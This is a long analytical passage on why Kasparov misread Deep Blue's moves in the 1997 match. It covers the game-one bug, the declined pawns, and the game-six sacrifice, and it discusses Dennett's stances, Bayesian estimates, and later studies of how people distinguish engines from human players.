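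The book, *Deep Thinking*, appeared in 2017. Klein copied the key passage into the forum thread on game two in December 2021. On what mattered most, Kasparov writes, "I was wrong and owe the Deep Blue team an apology." The moves that crushed his morale in game two were "unique only for the time". Within five years, he says, commercial programs on ordinary servers could reproduce all of Deep Blue's best moves and even improve on some of the humanlike ones. (Klein was not much impressed, and wrote that after defamatory claims without proof an apology is an obligation.)

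With this, Kasparov withdrew the argument he had based on the moves. He had reasoned in 1997 that no program could have played 37.Be4, so a person must have. That premise no longer held once ordinary programs played the move. By his own estimate, they did so by about 2002, before *Game Over* came out and some fifteen years before he apologised.

Kasparov has kept most of his complaints about IBM. According to Collins's summary of the book, he says IBM cared about winning rather than science and did not make the logs available. The second complaint is fair for the months after the match, but IBM had published the logs long before 2017. strategy+business' *The Sore Loser and the Supercomputer* describes his resentment at how much IBM's shares gained from the match. He also thinks less of the machine than he did in 1997. In a 2017 speech that IOL quotes, he said Deep Blue was as intelligent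 as an alarm clock, and that losing to a $10 million alarm clock had not made him feel any better.

Years later, when a television series about the two matches came out, Kasparov told an interviewer that he no longer held a grudge. But in *Kasparov On Facing Deep Blue* (Doggers), he still maintains that IBM bent the rules and that it posted a guard who understood Russian near the room where he and his team talked.

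## Whether the misreadings cost Kasparov the match

Kasparov lost the match by one point. A draw in game two or game six, or a win in any of the three drawn games, would have made the score 3–3, and any two of these results would have won him the match. Even a modest effect on his play could therefore have decided the outcome. In the popular account, the rook move in game one had such an effect, but Kasparov himself blames game two.

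### Nate Silver's thesis

The popular account comes from Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise* (2012). Its central claim, quoted in Boyd's 2015 radio essay *Did Kasparov Meet a Superior Intelligence?*, is that Kasparov thought 44...Rd1 "must be a sign of superior intelligence". On this view, the belief badly shook his confidence, and he never beat Deep Blue again.

Hsu had described the bug in *Behind Deep Blue* in 2002, ten years before Silver wrote about it. Silver added the claim about its consequences, which others then repeated with fewer reservations. A review of Silver's book in The Spectator states as fact that Kasparov "got spooked by a bug". Boyd adds that Kasparov wondered whether the machine had thrown the game to confuse him, but gives no source for this beyond Silver's book. *Man vs Machine*, a page on Kasparov's website, also makes the claim, saying that the mistaken conclusion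 led him to lose game two. However, the page refers to Kasparov in the third person and reads like a copied encyclopedia article, so it is weak evidence of his own view.

The story has five steps, and the evidence gets weaker after the first.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A bug produced 44...Rd1 | Hsu and Campbell, who both worked on the machine |
| Kasparov's team looked for a deep reason behind the move | Second-hand reports, with no named witness |
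| Kasparov himself took the move for superior intelligence | Silver's statement, with no quotation from Kasparov |
| This belief kept him from looking for the draw in game two | A theory of Campbell's, who says he doesn't know if it is true |
| It unsettled him for the rest of the match | Conjecture |

Kasparov denied the last two steps in 2014 through Greengard, who told Foo that Kasparov called the idea ridiculous and said the move "had no impact on his subsequent play". The denial is weak evidence on its own, since few champions would want to admit that a bug had fooled them. But it fits what he said in 1997, when his complaints were about game two. Seirawan reports in *1997 Rematch* that Kasparov asked for the printouts of all six games at the press conference after game six, but his example of play beyond his understanding was 37.Be4, from game two. In the passage of *Deep Thinking*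 where he apologizes, the moves that crushed his morale are also from game two.

Kasparov's expectations during game two are better evidence. Greengard told Foo that Kasparov had traps that computers always fell for, and that he set one in this game and waited. If he had decided the night before that Deep Blue could calculate a forced mate 20 moves away, he would hardly have expected it to fall for a trap that worked within a few moves. His shock when it declined the pawns suggests that he still took it for an ordinary pawn-grabbing program, so the rook move can't have changed his opinion much.

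In the forum thread about the bug, a poster arguing with Hyatt suggested a weaker version of the thesis, that the rook move was one of several things that worked against Kasparov and might help explain why he resigned game two. This version is harder to dismiss, because a theory he had only half believed on 3 May could have seemed more convincing after 37.Be4. But nobody has produced evidence for it. Hyatt called the whole connection "idle speculation" and thought it a stretch to blame a strange move in game one for Kasparov's mistake in game six.

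### How retellings merged the two games

Silver correctly placed the rook move in game one, but TIME's *Did Deep Blue Beat Kasparov Because of a System Glitch?* does not separate it from the move that led Kasparov to accuse IBM. It says that a surprising, "un-machine-like" move convinced Kasparov that IBM had cheated and, citing Wired, that this move may have been a glitch. But the move behind the accusation was 37.Be4, which came from an ordinary search. The article also says that Kasparov forfeited the match when he walked away from game two, although four games remained.

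The Chess Daily News report made a similar mistake when it illustrated the bug with Seirawan's praise for Deep Blue's play in game two. Twardy (2021) goes further in a blog post, recalling that a bug made Deep Blue play a random move and that Kasparov, spooked by it, panicked and resigned. Twardy thus presents the resignation in game two as the immediate result of the bug in game one.

The merged story is easy to remember because it has one mysterious move and one explanation. It also makes Deep Blue look worse than it was, since in that version the move that most impressed Kasparov was an accident.

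The confusion persisted in 2024, when Doggers interviewed Kasparov about *Rematch*, a television drama based on the two matches. By Doggers's description, the series spends perhaps ten minutes on 37.Be4, so it puts the great shock in the right game. But after Kasparov talked about 37.Be4 and the missed draw, Doggers replied that Hsu had later put "it" down to a bug, and discussed whether this bug had cost Deep Blue an outright win in game two. The bug in Hsu's book occurred in game one, and Hoane had fixed it before game two started. Kasparov didn't correct Doggers. He said that "somehow all these bugs work in their favor", although the game-one bug had produced an instantly losing move.

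### Games three to five

In his Time essay from the month of the match, quoted by Schaeffer and Plaat, Kasparov explained that game two "left a scar in my memory" and prevented his usual total concentration in the games that followed. He told Doggers 27 years later that what happened in game two had haunted him.

In the 2024 interview he also confirmed Greengard's account of the resignation. He said he would have played 45...Qe3 against a human, but thought the machine could not have missed it. If this is right, overestimating Deep Blue lost him a good chance of half a point, which would have tied the match. This is the most direct evidence that a misjudgement of the machine affected the score. But his memory of this game is not reliable. In the same interview he said that Deep Blue had spent 14 minutes on 37.Be4 and had turned down two or three pawns, but the log shows about three minutes,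 and there was at most one pawn to win. He was also slow to accept the next day that the position was a draw, which suggests that he had not simply seen the move and rejected it.

The next three games were all draws, and Kasparov had the better chances in each.

| Game | Kasparov's opening | Course of the game | Kasparov afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.d3, a rare first move | He got a dominating position, then gave up a pawn and had no serious winning chances | Animated, and talked about game two |
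| 4 | 1...c6 and 2...d6, new to his tournament play | He reached an endgame that looked winning and missed at least one win | Quiet, and indifferent to the missed chance |
| 5 | 1.Nf3 and 2.g3, as in game one | His advantage grew, but Deep Blue escaped with a perpetual check | Respectful of Deep Blue's play, but protested about the log |

Kasparov would probably have chosen similarly unusual openings even if game two had gone well. He told Doggers that he had prepared to play this way, keeping his pieces back "from the third row" in a style that wasn't his own, and he had already done so in game one, when none of his pieces crossed the fourth rank. Seirawan does mention Kasparov's growing tension when he discusses the openings, which might suggest a nervous reaction to game two. The openings hurt Kasparov because he kept reaching positions that didn't suit him, but he chose them because of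 his general idea of how computers play, not because of either misread move.

Game four is poor evidence of a collapse. Kasparov sacrificed a pawn in a way that surprised the experts, outplayed Deep Blue for a while, and simplified into the endgame when he was short of time. He calls it the cleanest game of the match. Strong players often miss wins in time trouble, so his missing one here needs no special explanation. His mood afterwards is better evidence. Schaeffer and Plaat had seen him exuberant after game one and angry after game three, but after game four he "looked dejected and beaten" to them, although the score was level.

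Game five fits Kasparov's account better. He had rested for two days, and it was his last game with White, yet Schaeffer and Plaat found that his play lacked energy and that he failed to exploit some questionable opening moves by Deep Blue. One of theseTheir moves, 11...h5, confused him because he did not expect a computer to push that pawn in the opening. He still got a large advantage later. Commentators praised the play, but Kasparov now says engines show that he missed a win and that both sides played very poorly.

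Kasparov also lost a game to Deep Blue early in the 1996 match, and one of its moves, a pawn sacrifice, struck him as "extremely human". According to TIME, he regained his confidence after working out that the machine had simply calculated far enough to see a material gain, and he went on to win the match. In 1997 he found no explanation that satisfied him while the match was on. This supports the idea that being unable to explain the machine's play hurt him more than losing the game. But the 1997 machine was also much stronger, which might be enough to explain why he didn't recover.

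The effect of misreading the declined pawns is also hard to separate from the effects of the week's other events. By 6 May Kasparov had lost a game, learned that he had resigned in a position his team thought drawn, and begun to suspect IBM of cheating. The suspicion came largely from the misreading, but the loss and the missed draw would have hurt him even if he had understood 37.Be4.

Vladimir Kramnik, who took Kasparov's world title in 2000, thinks that nerves decided the match. In his foreword to Müller and Schaeffer's *Man Versus Machine* (2018), he writes that Kasparov was still a much stronger player than Deep Blue but was distracted by the publicity. While preparing for his own match against Fritz, Kramnik used that program on a laptop to go through the 1997 games. When a move required deep calculation, Fritz chose the same one as Deep Blue nine times out of ten, and Fritz's positional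 choices were usually slightly better. Kramnik was shocked that Kasparov had lost to such an opponent. Schaeffer and Plaat also think that Kasparov played the better chess, but they attribute the result to Deep Blue's improvement since 1996, his poor preparation and his choice of openings.

### The knight sacrifice in game six

Kasparov played Black in the last game, on 11 May, and chose the Caro-Kann Defence, which he rarely played. The game followed well-known moves through White's seventh, 7.N1f3, which left White with knights on f3 and g5. Kasparov then attacked the knight on g5 with 7...h6. Seirawan writes that Black is fine if the knight goes back to e4.

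Deep Blue played 8.Nxe6 instead, giving up the knight for a pawn. White loses 210 by the piece values given earlier, or about two pawns, and has no quick way to win the material back. In return, Black's king can no longer castle and is stuck in the middle of the board, where it and the queen obstruct Black's other pieces. Kasparov answered with 8...Qe7, a known mistake. White had won every game with that move in Seirawan's database. Ten moves later he had lost his queen for a rook and a bishop, and he resigned after 19.c4, about an hour into the game.

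Deep Blue played the knight sacrifice from its opening book rather than calculating it during the game. Doggers notes that both Hsu and Benjamin say the move had been in the book for weeks, and Seirawan remarks in his notes that the machine "was told to sacrifice a Knight". Kasparov may therefore have been right that a program of the time would not choose such a move by its own search. But he was also playing against the opening book, which grandmasters had written.

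Illescas, one of those grandmasters, gave a different date in 2009, telling *New In Chess* that the team had worked on this variation on the morning of the game. *Kasparov slams Illescas 'confession'* (The Chess Connoisseur, 2009) summarises Kasparov's letter to the editors in reply. He wrote that some of Illescas's comments "justify, if not entirely vindicate" his doubts about IBM. He had never played the line before, so he could not see why anyone would prepare for it that morning, and he was still asking Doggers the same question in 2024.

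Kasparov had also begun game four with 1...c6, four days earlier, so anyone preparing Deep Blue's next game with White would have looked at the Caro-Kann. The line he chose was a common one. The rules did not forbid IBM from changing the opening book between games, so even if the team had entered the move that morning, it would have been lucky preparation rather than cheating. Illescas has since backed away from his version. He told Doggers by email that he agreed with Benjamin, who "knew better about the Caro–Kann". Both accounts could be true if the team spent the morning checking a line that was already in the book.

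It is less clear why Kasparov allowed the sacrifice. Schaeffer and Plaat think he mixed up his moves. The normal order is 7...Bd6 first and ...h6 a move later, when the sacrifice is much less dangerous. Seirawan agrees, and describes Kasparov looking as if struck by lightning, then clutching his head. But he would have looked just as horrified if a deliberate risk had gone wrong.

Kasparov told Doggers that he took the risk because he "just believed it would never take on e6." The Chessprogramming wiki likewise says that he knew about the sacrifice but assumed that 7...h6 was not in Deep Blue's opening book and expected the knight to retreat. Hsu suggests in his book that 7...h6 may have been a deliberate attempt to exploit a weakness of computers.

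A story from outside the team fits this version. The chess master Malcolm Pein told Doggers that Kasparov's team was convinced Deep Blue took its opening moves from ChessGenius, a popular commercial program, and asked him to buy them a copy. Pein told them he was certain they were wrong, but bought it anyway. Kasparov didn't remember the program's name, but he did remember looking at this position before the game, partly on Friedel's advice, and seeing the knight go back to e4 after 7...h6. If so, he had prepared the move, which seems more likely than a mixed-up move order. However, his account comes long after the event, and he admits he still doesn't understand why he wanted the position even if the knight retreated.

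On this explanation, 8.Nxe6 was the third Deep Blue move that Kasparov's side misread, after the rook move and the declined pawns. As in game two, when he expected the machine to take pawns, Kasparov assumed a computer would put material first, so he did not expect it to give up a knight in game six. He also based his expectation on a commercial program again, a week after seeing how differently Deep Blue could play.

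This is a problem for the theory that Kasparov lost the match because he was in awe of Deep Blue. If he had believed that the machine saw everything, he would not have risked the deciding game on it missing a strong move already known from other games. He still thought he could predict its play, even though he was saying in public that it was beyond his understanding.

Kasparov's state of mind probably affected the rest of the game. Seirawan reports that Kasparov told his trainers after game five that the match was over. At the press conference, Kasparov said that he had not felt like playing and that he was scared because of what had happened in the earlier games. He told Doggers that when he saw 8.Nxe6 he wanted to finish as soon as possible, and that a rest day after game five would have made a difference. Seirawan thought Kasparov could have fought on, and called the final resignation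 premature. He would have tried the quiet 11...a5, inviting Deep Blue to win material in ways that would free Black's pieces. Fear and exhaustion could explain why Kasparov put up so little resistance, but not why he expected the knight to retreat.

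## Why the two moves looked intended

Kasparov spent the match trying to predict a machine whose workings he could not see. In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) used almost the same situation, a person playing against a chess computer, to explain three ways of predicting what a thing will do. He called them stances, and they help show where Kasparov went wrong in reading each move.

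### Dennett's chess computer

Taking the physical stance means predicting an object's behaviour from its actual state and the laws of nature. For a chess computer, this would mean tracing electrical signals through the circuits until a move came out. Dennett calls this pointless labour, though it would work in principle. He says people mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, as when they predict that a machine won't respond because it isn't plugged in.

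Taking the design stance means predicting what a thing will do from how its makers meant it to work. Someone with a copy of the program could work out the computer's next move by following the instructions by hand, without knowing anything about the physics of the chips. The prediction fails if some part doesn't work as designed.

The intentional stance treats the computer as a rational agent with beliefs and goals. The opponent works out the best move for winning, given the information the program has, and expects the computer to play it. This assumes that the machine is working as designed and that the design is good enough to find the best move. Dennett thought this stance was already the only practical way to predict the best chess programs of 1971, which had become too complex for even their designers to follow from the design stance. He thought it was enough that treating a computer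 as if it had beliefs gave useful predictions, and he did not claim that it really had them.

The intentional stance explains a move by finding a reason for it, so it cannot explain a move caused by a fault, which has no reason behind it. To explain such a move, one has to stop looking for reasons and ask how the machine works. Dennett observes that people are slow to do this. When a prediction fails, they first change their minds about what the agent knows or wants, and only later question its rationality.

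The bug in game one fits this scheme a little awkwardly. Dennett says that only the physical stance can predict a malfunction, but his examples are of hardware trouble, and nobody has reported that Deep Blue's hardware failed on 3 May. The program ran as written, but the code contained a mistake. A person who traced the faulty code line by line could in principle have predicted 44...Rd1 from the design stance, though not by asking what a rational player would do. A person who knew only what each part was for would have predicted 44...Rf5, because the search was supposed to find the best move and the rest of the program to play it.

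### A reason for the rook move

The reasoning that Hsu and others attribute to Kasparov's team follows Dennett's order closely. The natural defence was 44...Rf5, and Deep Blue had played something else. If it was choosing rationally, it must have known something bad about 44...Rf5, and a forced mate too deep for a human to see would do. (Kasparov attacks Nate Silver's version of this story in *Deep Thinking*, as Collins reports.)

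Dennett's own examples of such adjustments take knowledge away from the agent, by supposing that he hasn't heard or doesn't know English. Kasparov's team instead credited Deep Blue with extra knowledge, which is much harder to check. If they looked for the mate and didn't find it, Deep Blue could simply have calculated further than they had. Their theory would also have explained almost any of Black's 25 legal moves, since they could always suppose that the alternatives lost in some way they couldn't see.

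Deep Blue's earlier play should have counted against the theory. Dennett writes that an opponent starts with a high regard for a chess computer's rationality and lowers it when the computer's play reveals flaws. Deep Blue had already shown several flaws by move 44 of game one, yet Kasparov reportedly raised his estimate of its rationality.

### The declined pawns as a calculation

In game two Kasparov had to explain a good move, 37.Be4, rather than a bad one. He was weighing whether Deep Blue had chosen it by itself or a person had helped. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, shows how much the move should have changed his mind. The numbers here are illustrative, because nobody knows the true ones.

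Suppose that, before seeing the move, Kasparov thought there was a 1% chance of human help. Suppose also that a grandmaster choosing for the machine would play 37.Be4 half the time, and that an unaided machine would play it one time in a thousand. In 100,000 such games, a person would help in 1,000, and 500 of those would produce 37.Be4. The machine would play the other 99,000 unaided, and 99 of those would produce the move. A person would therefore have helped in 500 of the 599 games with 37.Be4, or about 83%.

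The result depends heavily on how often an unaided machine would play the move:

| Chance that an unaided machine plays 37.Be4 | Games with help and 37.Be4 | Games without help and 37.Be4 | Chance of human help, given 37.Be4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 500 | 99 | 83% |
| 0.5% | 500 | 495 | 50% |
| 5% | 500 | 4,950 | 9% |
| 30% | 500 | 29,700 | 1.7% |

Anyone who believed the figure in the top row ought to have suspected human help. Kasparov's updating was reasonable, but his estimate of what machines do was wrong. If a machine had a 30% chance of playing the move, seeing it would hardly change the 1% probability of human help he started with. The 30% figure is easy to defend for Deep Blue, because the two moves' scores in its log were five hundredths of a pawn apart. Hyatt, who saw his own program switch back and forth between them, thought the choice depended more on the time limit for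 the search than on anything else.

A general distrust of IBM would not have been enough to support the charge. Someone who initially put the chance of human help at 10%, and the chance that the machine would play 37.Be4 at 30%, would end at about a 16% chance of human help. Kasparov needed to be nearly certain that a machine wouldn't play the move, and it is hard to see how he could have been. Suppose he had tried ten programs and all ten had played 37.Qb6. Under a rule of thumb from the mathematician Laplace, a result that hasn't appeared in *n* trials has about a 1 in *n* + 2 chance of appearing in the next one. For ten programs that is 1 in 12, or about 8%, which would bring the chance of human help down to about 6%. He would have needed nearly 200 programs to reach even odds of human help, and they would all have had to resemble Deep Blue.

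Kasparov also had a theory of why programs took pawns, which was that they judged positions mainly by material. A good theory can justify a very low probability from only a few examples. But this one could do so only if it held for Deep Blue, and IBM had spent a year reworking how the machine evaluated positions.

Kasparov's praise for 37.Be4 also weakened his case that a human had helped the machine. He said that only the world's top players could find the move. If so, a grandmaster helping the machine might have chosen it only 10% of the time rather than 50%. Even if an unaided machine played it only one time in a thousand, this change would lower the chance of human help from 83% to about 50%.

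### Adding the missed draw

Kasparov's other piece of evidence was the apparent draw that Deep Blue allowed at move 45. His aide Greengard asked Foo how something could "play like God, then play like an idiot" in the same game. Foo answered that this was just what one would expect from a machine, which has no consistent style.

Whether the missed draw suggests human help depends on how often an unaided machine would have missed it. Suppose Deep Blue with human help would have missed it half the time. If Kasparov thought a machine alone would miss it only 5% of the time, the oversight is ten times as likely with help, and his 83% rises to 98%. But the draw lay beyond Deep Blue's search horizon, so a better figure for the machine alone might be 80%. The oversight is then slightly more likely without help, and the 1.7% falls to about 1%. With help, either the grandmaster or the search could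 have caught the problem, although the grandmasters in the press room didn't notice it at first either. The missed draw is therefore weak evidence, if anything against human help.

45.Ra6, which allowed a draw, did not fit Kasparov's theory very well. He suspected that people were occasionally influencing the machine's choices. If machines never missed such draws, Deep Blue would have found this one, and a person would have had to overrule it to play 45.Ra6. The same person who improved the machine's play at move 37 would then have spoiled it at move 45.

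In his *Time* essay from later that month, Kasparov wrote that he could have escaped by sacrificing a piece, but "I trusted the machine's calculations" and resigned. He gave a similar account in 2024, but the essay is better evidence that overestimating Deep Blue contributed to his resignation, because he wrote it much closer to the event. When he learned of the draw the next day, he kept his high opinion of how computers calculate and began to doubt that a computer had been choosing the moves, though he could have concluded that the machine calculated less well than he had thought. This again follows the order Dennett describes, in which people give up the assumption of rationality last.

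### Two different errors

| | The rook move, game one | The declined pawns, game two |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the choice | Bad | Good |
| Actual cause | A bug that replaced the result of the search | An ordinary search and evaluation |
| Suspected cause | A very deep calculation | Human help |
| Estimate of the machine's ability | Too high | Too low |

In game one, Deep Blue played the rook move 44...Rd1 because of a fault. Kasparov's team supplied a reason for the move where there was none, and credited the machine with insight. In game two, Kasparov credited a person with a good move that the machine had found by itself. Projecting intent onto a machine describes the first mistake much better than the second, though people often describe both that way.

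Deep Blue declined the pawns because its search had compared 37.Qb6 with 37.Be4 and found a drawback in 37.Qb6. On Dennett's view, it is acceptable to say that Deep Blue played 37.Be4 because it wanted to stop ...e4, as long as this description helps predict what it does next. Kasparov was right that something had weighed the alternatives, but he did not accept that it was the machine, although he could fairly have attributed that purpose to it.

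Kasparov was also reasoning largely from the design stance in game two. He expected Deep Blue to take the pawns because of how he thought programs were built, but its evaluation differed from the one he had in mind. His mistake is better described as misjudging the machine's ability than as projecting intent onto it. He did write of "a very human sense of danger" and suspected human involvement, which supports the other description, but he would hardly have done so if he had thought an ordinary program could play the move.

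How human each move looked also affected how Kasparov and his team explained it. In *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020) discuss AlphaZero, a later program that taught itself chess, and suggest that an alien style of play makes people less inclined to treat a program as human. The two misreadings partly support this. Kasparov suspected that a grandmaster was behind 37.Be4 because it resembled a strong grandmaster's play. 44...Rd1 looked like nothing a person would play, but his team still assumed there was a reason for it and explained it by a calculation no person could make.

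### In defence of Kasparov's reasoning

Looking for a purpose behind a strong opponent's moves is usually the right thing to do. A player who dismisses an odd move as a mistake may miss a threat and lose the game, while looking for the move's purpose takes only a few minutes. Dennett recommends the same approach to anyone who can no longer outguess a program by knowing how it works, and Kasparov adopted it after the match. He wrote in *Time* that there should be no special strategy against computers, and that to beat this machine he just had to play great chess.

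Strange-looking moves can also be good ones, especially in endgames. The grandmaster John Nunn studied endgame databases, which give perfect play for positions with few pieces. Miller and colleagues cite his study as evidence that the best moves can look "foreign and outright weird" to people. The endgame in game one had too many pieces for a database, but the idea that a computer might find something there that humans could not was reasonable in itself.

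The case for Kasparov's estimate in game two is that he based it on the programs he knew, and Fritz was a fair sample of what was available. Klein, who is critical of Kasparov, concedes that Deep Blue was easy to misjudge from outside, because its developers said it was powerful but an IBM machine had lost to Fritz in 1995. Anyone without a background in computer science could reasonably have trusted that result over the developers' claims.

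IBM also held the information that would have corrected his estimate, including the logs and the changes to the evaluation. He had some reason to suspect deliberate deception as well. *What Deep Blue Learned From Grandmasters* reports that the list of improvements Tan drew up in March 1996 included a way to disguise the computer's strategy on the board, but does not say whether the team built it. Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich write that Kasparov's camp considered whether IBM had made Deep Blue play in its old style in game one, to surprise them with its new abilities in game two. The camp had no evidence for this, but a competitor might do such a thing.

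Tan replied that Kasparov had been told enough and had not listened. "Garry didn't believe we were doing what we said we were doing," he told the New York Times. This criticism is only partly fair, since a general promise of better chess knowledge would not have let Kasparov predict how Deep Blue would handle a particular pawn.

His experience in the 1996 match is a stronger objection. In his essay on that match, *The day that I sensed a new kind of intelligence*, Kasparov explained that the pawn sacrifice he had found so human was not a real sacrifice, because Deep Blue had calculated that it would win the pawn back six moves later. That should have made him more cautious about saying what a computer could not do.

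The explanation was easier to find in 1996, however, because Kasparov saw Deep Blue win its pawn back during the game. After 37.Be4 there was no such gain, and the drawback of 37.Qb6 appeared only in lines that nobody played. To find it, he needed the log, or a fast computer and a lot of time. That is a good excuse for being puzzled and for asking IBM to explain, but a weaker one for suggesting in public, two days after the game, that people had been choosing the moves.

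### Would engineering knowledge have helped?

Klein thinks Kasparov judged Deep Blue too much as a chess player would and too little as an engineer would. If Kasparov's team had understood how hard it is to program a massively parallel machine with custom chips, Klein writes, they might have given a bug "a much higher probability". The processors in such a machine must exchange results at the correct moment, which is notoriously difficult to get right.

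Deep Blue's history supports him. Klein, drawing on Hsu's book, reports that Hsu spent weeks on errors in how Deep Blue handled *en passant*, a special pawn capture. The machine also had a "ghost queen", a nonexistent queen that sometimes appeared in a corner of the board during the search and ruined the evaluation. The New York Times reported that the team found this fault in February 1997, less than three months before the match, and took two weeks to fix it. But the newspaper published the story on 18 May, a week after the last game, so Kasparov's team could not have used it to interpret the rook move.

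Engineering knowledge would have helped at least as much by making it harder to believe that Deep Blue had found a forced mate 40 plies deep, when its searches averaged about 12. A poster arguing with Hyatt suggested that many chess programs have a serious bug that shows up once in a hundred or a thousand games. Even at the lower rate, a bug would have been a better explanation than a mate found at that depth.

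The same goes for game two. Klein explains that a program that does little more than count pawns becomes "an incredibly powerful pawn snatcher" on fast hardware. A program thus grabs pawns because of how it evaluates positions, which programmers can change. A player who understood this would not have put the chance of 37.Be4 as low as one in a thousand for a machine whose evaluation he had never seen.

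Technical knowledge did not stop everyone from looking for a purpose, though. When Hyatt dismissed the story of the random move, he asked who would program a chess engine to do such a thing. He was looking for the programmers' purpose rather than the machine's, but programmers don't intend bugs.

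## Experiments on how people judge and predict machine players

In 1997 Kasparov had to judge from the moves alone whether a person had chosen some of them. Alan Turing set chess players a similar problem in his 1948 report "Intelligent Machinery". *Turing's First Imitation Game* (Temtsin and Bartneck, 2026) quotes the passage in full. In Turing's experiment, A and C are rather poor chess players, and B operates a "paper machine", working out a chess program's moves by hand. C plays from a separate room against either A or the paper machine. Turing thought C "may find it quite difficult to tell which he is playing". He said he had done a rougher version of the experiment, but gave no numerical results.

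In the same report, Turing wrote that "we have little temptation to imagine intelligence" when we can explain and predict a thing's behaviour or see little plan behind it. The rook move in game one, 44...Rd1, fits this quite well. The move had no plan behind it, but Kasparov's team could not explain it and reportedly imagined a plan.

Temtsin and Bartneck suggest that Turing wanted poor players because they choose moves mostly by searching through possibilities, as a program does, while strong players rely more on recognising familiar patterns. If this is right, a person and a machine should be hardest to tell apart at a low level of play, and a grandmaster's moves should stand out more. Turing's game also differs from Kasparov's situation because C faces the same opponent throughout, whereas Kasparov suspected that a machine played most of the moves and got human help with a few.

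Kasparov suspected that a human had helped Deep Blue. An early experiment tried the reverse, having a person secretly play a computer's moves against a grandmaster. According to Gizmodo's *The “chess Turing test”*, a team from the chess company ChessBase hid a radio receiver under the hair of one of German grandmaster Helmut Pfleger's opponents. The team entered Pfleger's moves into a computer and radioed its replies to the opponent. Pfleger won most of his games, including the one against the computer's moves. This is only an anecdote, since it involved one grandmaster and one relayed game, but it shows how easily a person at the board can pass on moves chosen elsewhere.

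### Can players tell a program from a person?

Eisma, Koerts and de Winter (2024), in *Turing Tests in Chess*, ran a proper version with modern programs. Their 24 participants had an average rating of 1564 on the scale of the chess website Lichess, which is ordinary amateur strength. Each played eight games, with five minutes for all their moves, and met each of four opponents twice:

- a human player rated 1136,
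- Maia, a program trained on human games to imitate players rated around 1100,
- the engine Stockfish 16, weakened by making it sometimes choose a lower-ranked move, and
- Stockfish 16 at full strength, far above any human.

The games started at move 10 from roughly equal positions with no forced moves. The experimenter played every reply after 10 seconds so that participants could not identify the programs by their speed. After each game, the participants said whether they had faced a human or an engine.

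| Opponent | Judged an engine | Judged a human | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 14 | 34 | 71% |
| Maia | 15 | 33 | 31% |
| Stockfish, weakened | 30 | 18 | 63% |
| Stockfish, full strength | 36 | 12 | 75% |

The participants were right in 115 of 192 games, or 60%. Someone who called every opponent an engine would have been right in 75%, but the participants could not know this because the experimenter had told them only that the proportions might vary. They judged Maia to be human almost exactly as often as they judged the real person to be. They were about equally confident whichever opponent they had faced, so their confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy.

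Eisma and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4o, to summarise the comments participants made in 2024. One reason participants gave for calling full-strength Stockfish an engine was that it avoided obvious captures. In 1997 Kasparov had taken Deep Blue's refusal to go after pawns as a sign of a human. The change probably reflects what people have learned about programs since then. But the participants who took the weakened Stockfish for a human also mentioned that it had failed to capture pieces when it could.

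Eisma and colleagues conclude that such judgements depend heavily on what the judge expects of people and machines. They cite an earlier study of a self-driving car in which some observers thought hard braking looked human, while others thought it looked like a computer detecting an obstacle too late.

The experiment is weaker evidence on whether a world champion could do better. Stronger participants tended to recognise full-strength Stockfish more often, but they also tended to be fooled by Maia more often. The correlation between rating and the answer "human" was −0.37 for Stockfish and 0.38 for Maia, and with 24 people neither is statistically significant. The opponents also differed greatly in strength, so participants may have judged that opponents who beat them easily were engines. Kasparov could not use that clue, because Deep Blue was playing at about the level of a top grandmaster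 in game two, and he could not tell from a move's strength whether it came from the machine or a human helper. He also had to win the game, whereas Eisma's participants had been told to identify their opponent.

Later programs imitate people more closely. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), Zhang, Jacob and colleagues trained a program called Allie on 91 million fast games from Lichess. Allie learned to imitate which moves people choose, how long they think, and when they resign. Thinking time matters because players use it as evidence, as Kasparov did when he complained about Deep Blue's long pauses. Zhang and colleagues then had several versions of Allie, along with Maia, play 7,483 games against 2,412 people. Against opponents rated about 2500, the best version performed at 2528, roughly a grandmaster's level.

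Some of these players said that Allie felt human, but all of them knew it was a program, which may have affected what they noticed. For example, they complained of blunders late in the game, although Allie predicted human moves more accurately late in games than earlier. Zhang and colleagues say that a proper Turing test, in which players don't know what they are facing, has yet to be done.

The first choice of Allie, a program trained on millions of human games, matched the move a human actually played 55.7% of the time, against 51.6% for Maia. These were fast games between players of all levels, and a grandmaster's moves in a slow game may be easier or harder to predict. But if Allie still gets over 40% of moves wrong, a person's failure to predict one move is weak evidence about whether a human or a machine chose it.

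Nobody seems to have tested whether a leading grandmaster, in a slow game with money at stake, can spot a few human moves among a machine's. *Maia-2* (2024) describes a randomised trial in which players asked Maia's successor for a rematch 41.2% of the time, almost one percentage point more than with the first Maia. The trial measured whether people wanted to play the program again, not whether they could identify it. Maia-2 also puts all the strongest players into one group, and its developers say that modelling the very best remains difficult.

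### What people expect a machine to find hard

Kasparov could not see how one machine could find 37.Be4 and then miss the apparent draw at move 45. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) propose that people judge an AI system as they would a person, assuming that it has some overall level of ability and that what is hard for people is hard for it too. This reasoning, which they call human projection, makes a combination like the one Kasparov saw puzzling.

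On this view, failing an easy problem is much stronger evidence of weakness than failing a hard one. Suppose an observer thinks a system is equally likely to be able or weak. An able system solves 95% of easy problems and 40% of hard ones, while a weak system solves 60% and 10%. If the system fails an easy problem, the chance that it is able drops from 50% to 5/(5 + 40), or 11%. If it fails a hard one, the chance drops only to 60/(60 + 90), or 40%. By the same logic, success on a hard problem raises the estimate more than success on an easy one. This reasoning is sensible if the observer's ranking of problems matches how difficult they are for the system, but it can be badly misleading otherwise.

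Dreyfuss and Raux studied how people predict ChatGPT's performance on 414 multiple-choice problems from school mathematics tests. They measured a problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for people, and its success was unrelated to how hard people found a problem. The researchers then paid participants for accurate predictions. Of these participants, 222 predicted a randomly chosen person's performance and 911 predicted ChatGPT's.

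When the share of people who failed a problem rose by ten percentage points, participants lowered their predicted success by 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's actual success was unrelated to the share of people who failed. Participants also lost more faith in ChatGPT after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one, and gained more after it solved a hard problem than after it solved an easy one.

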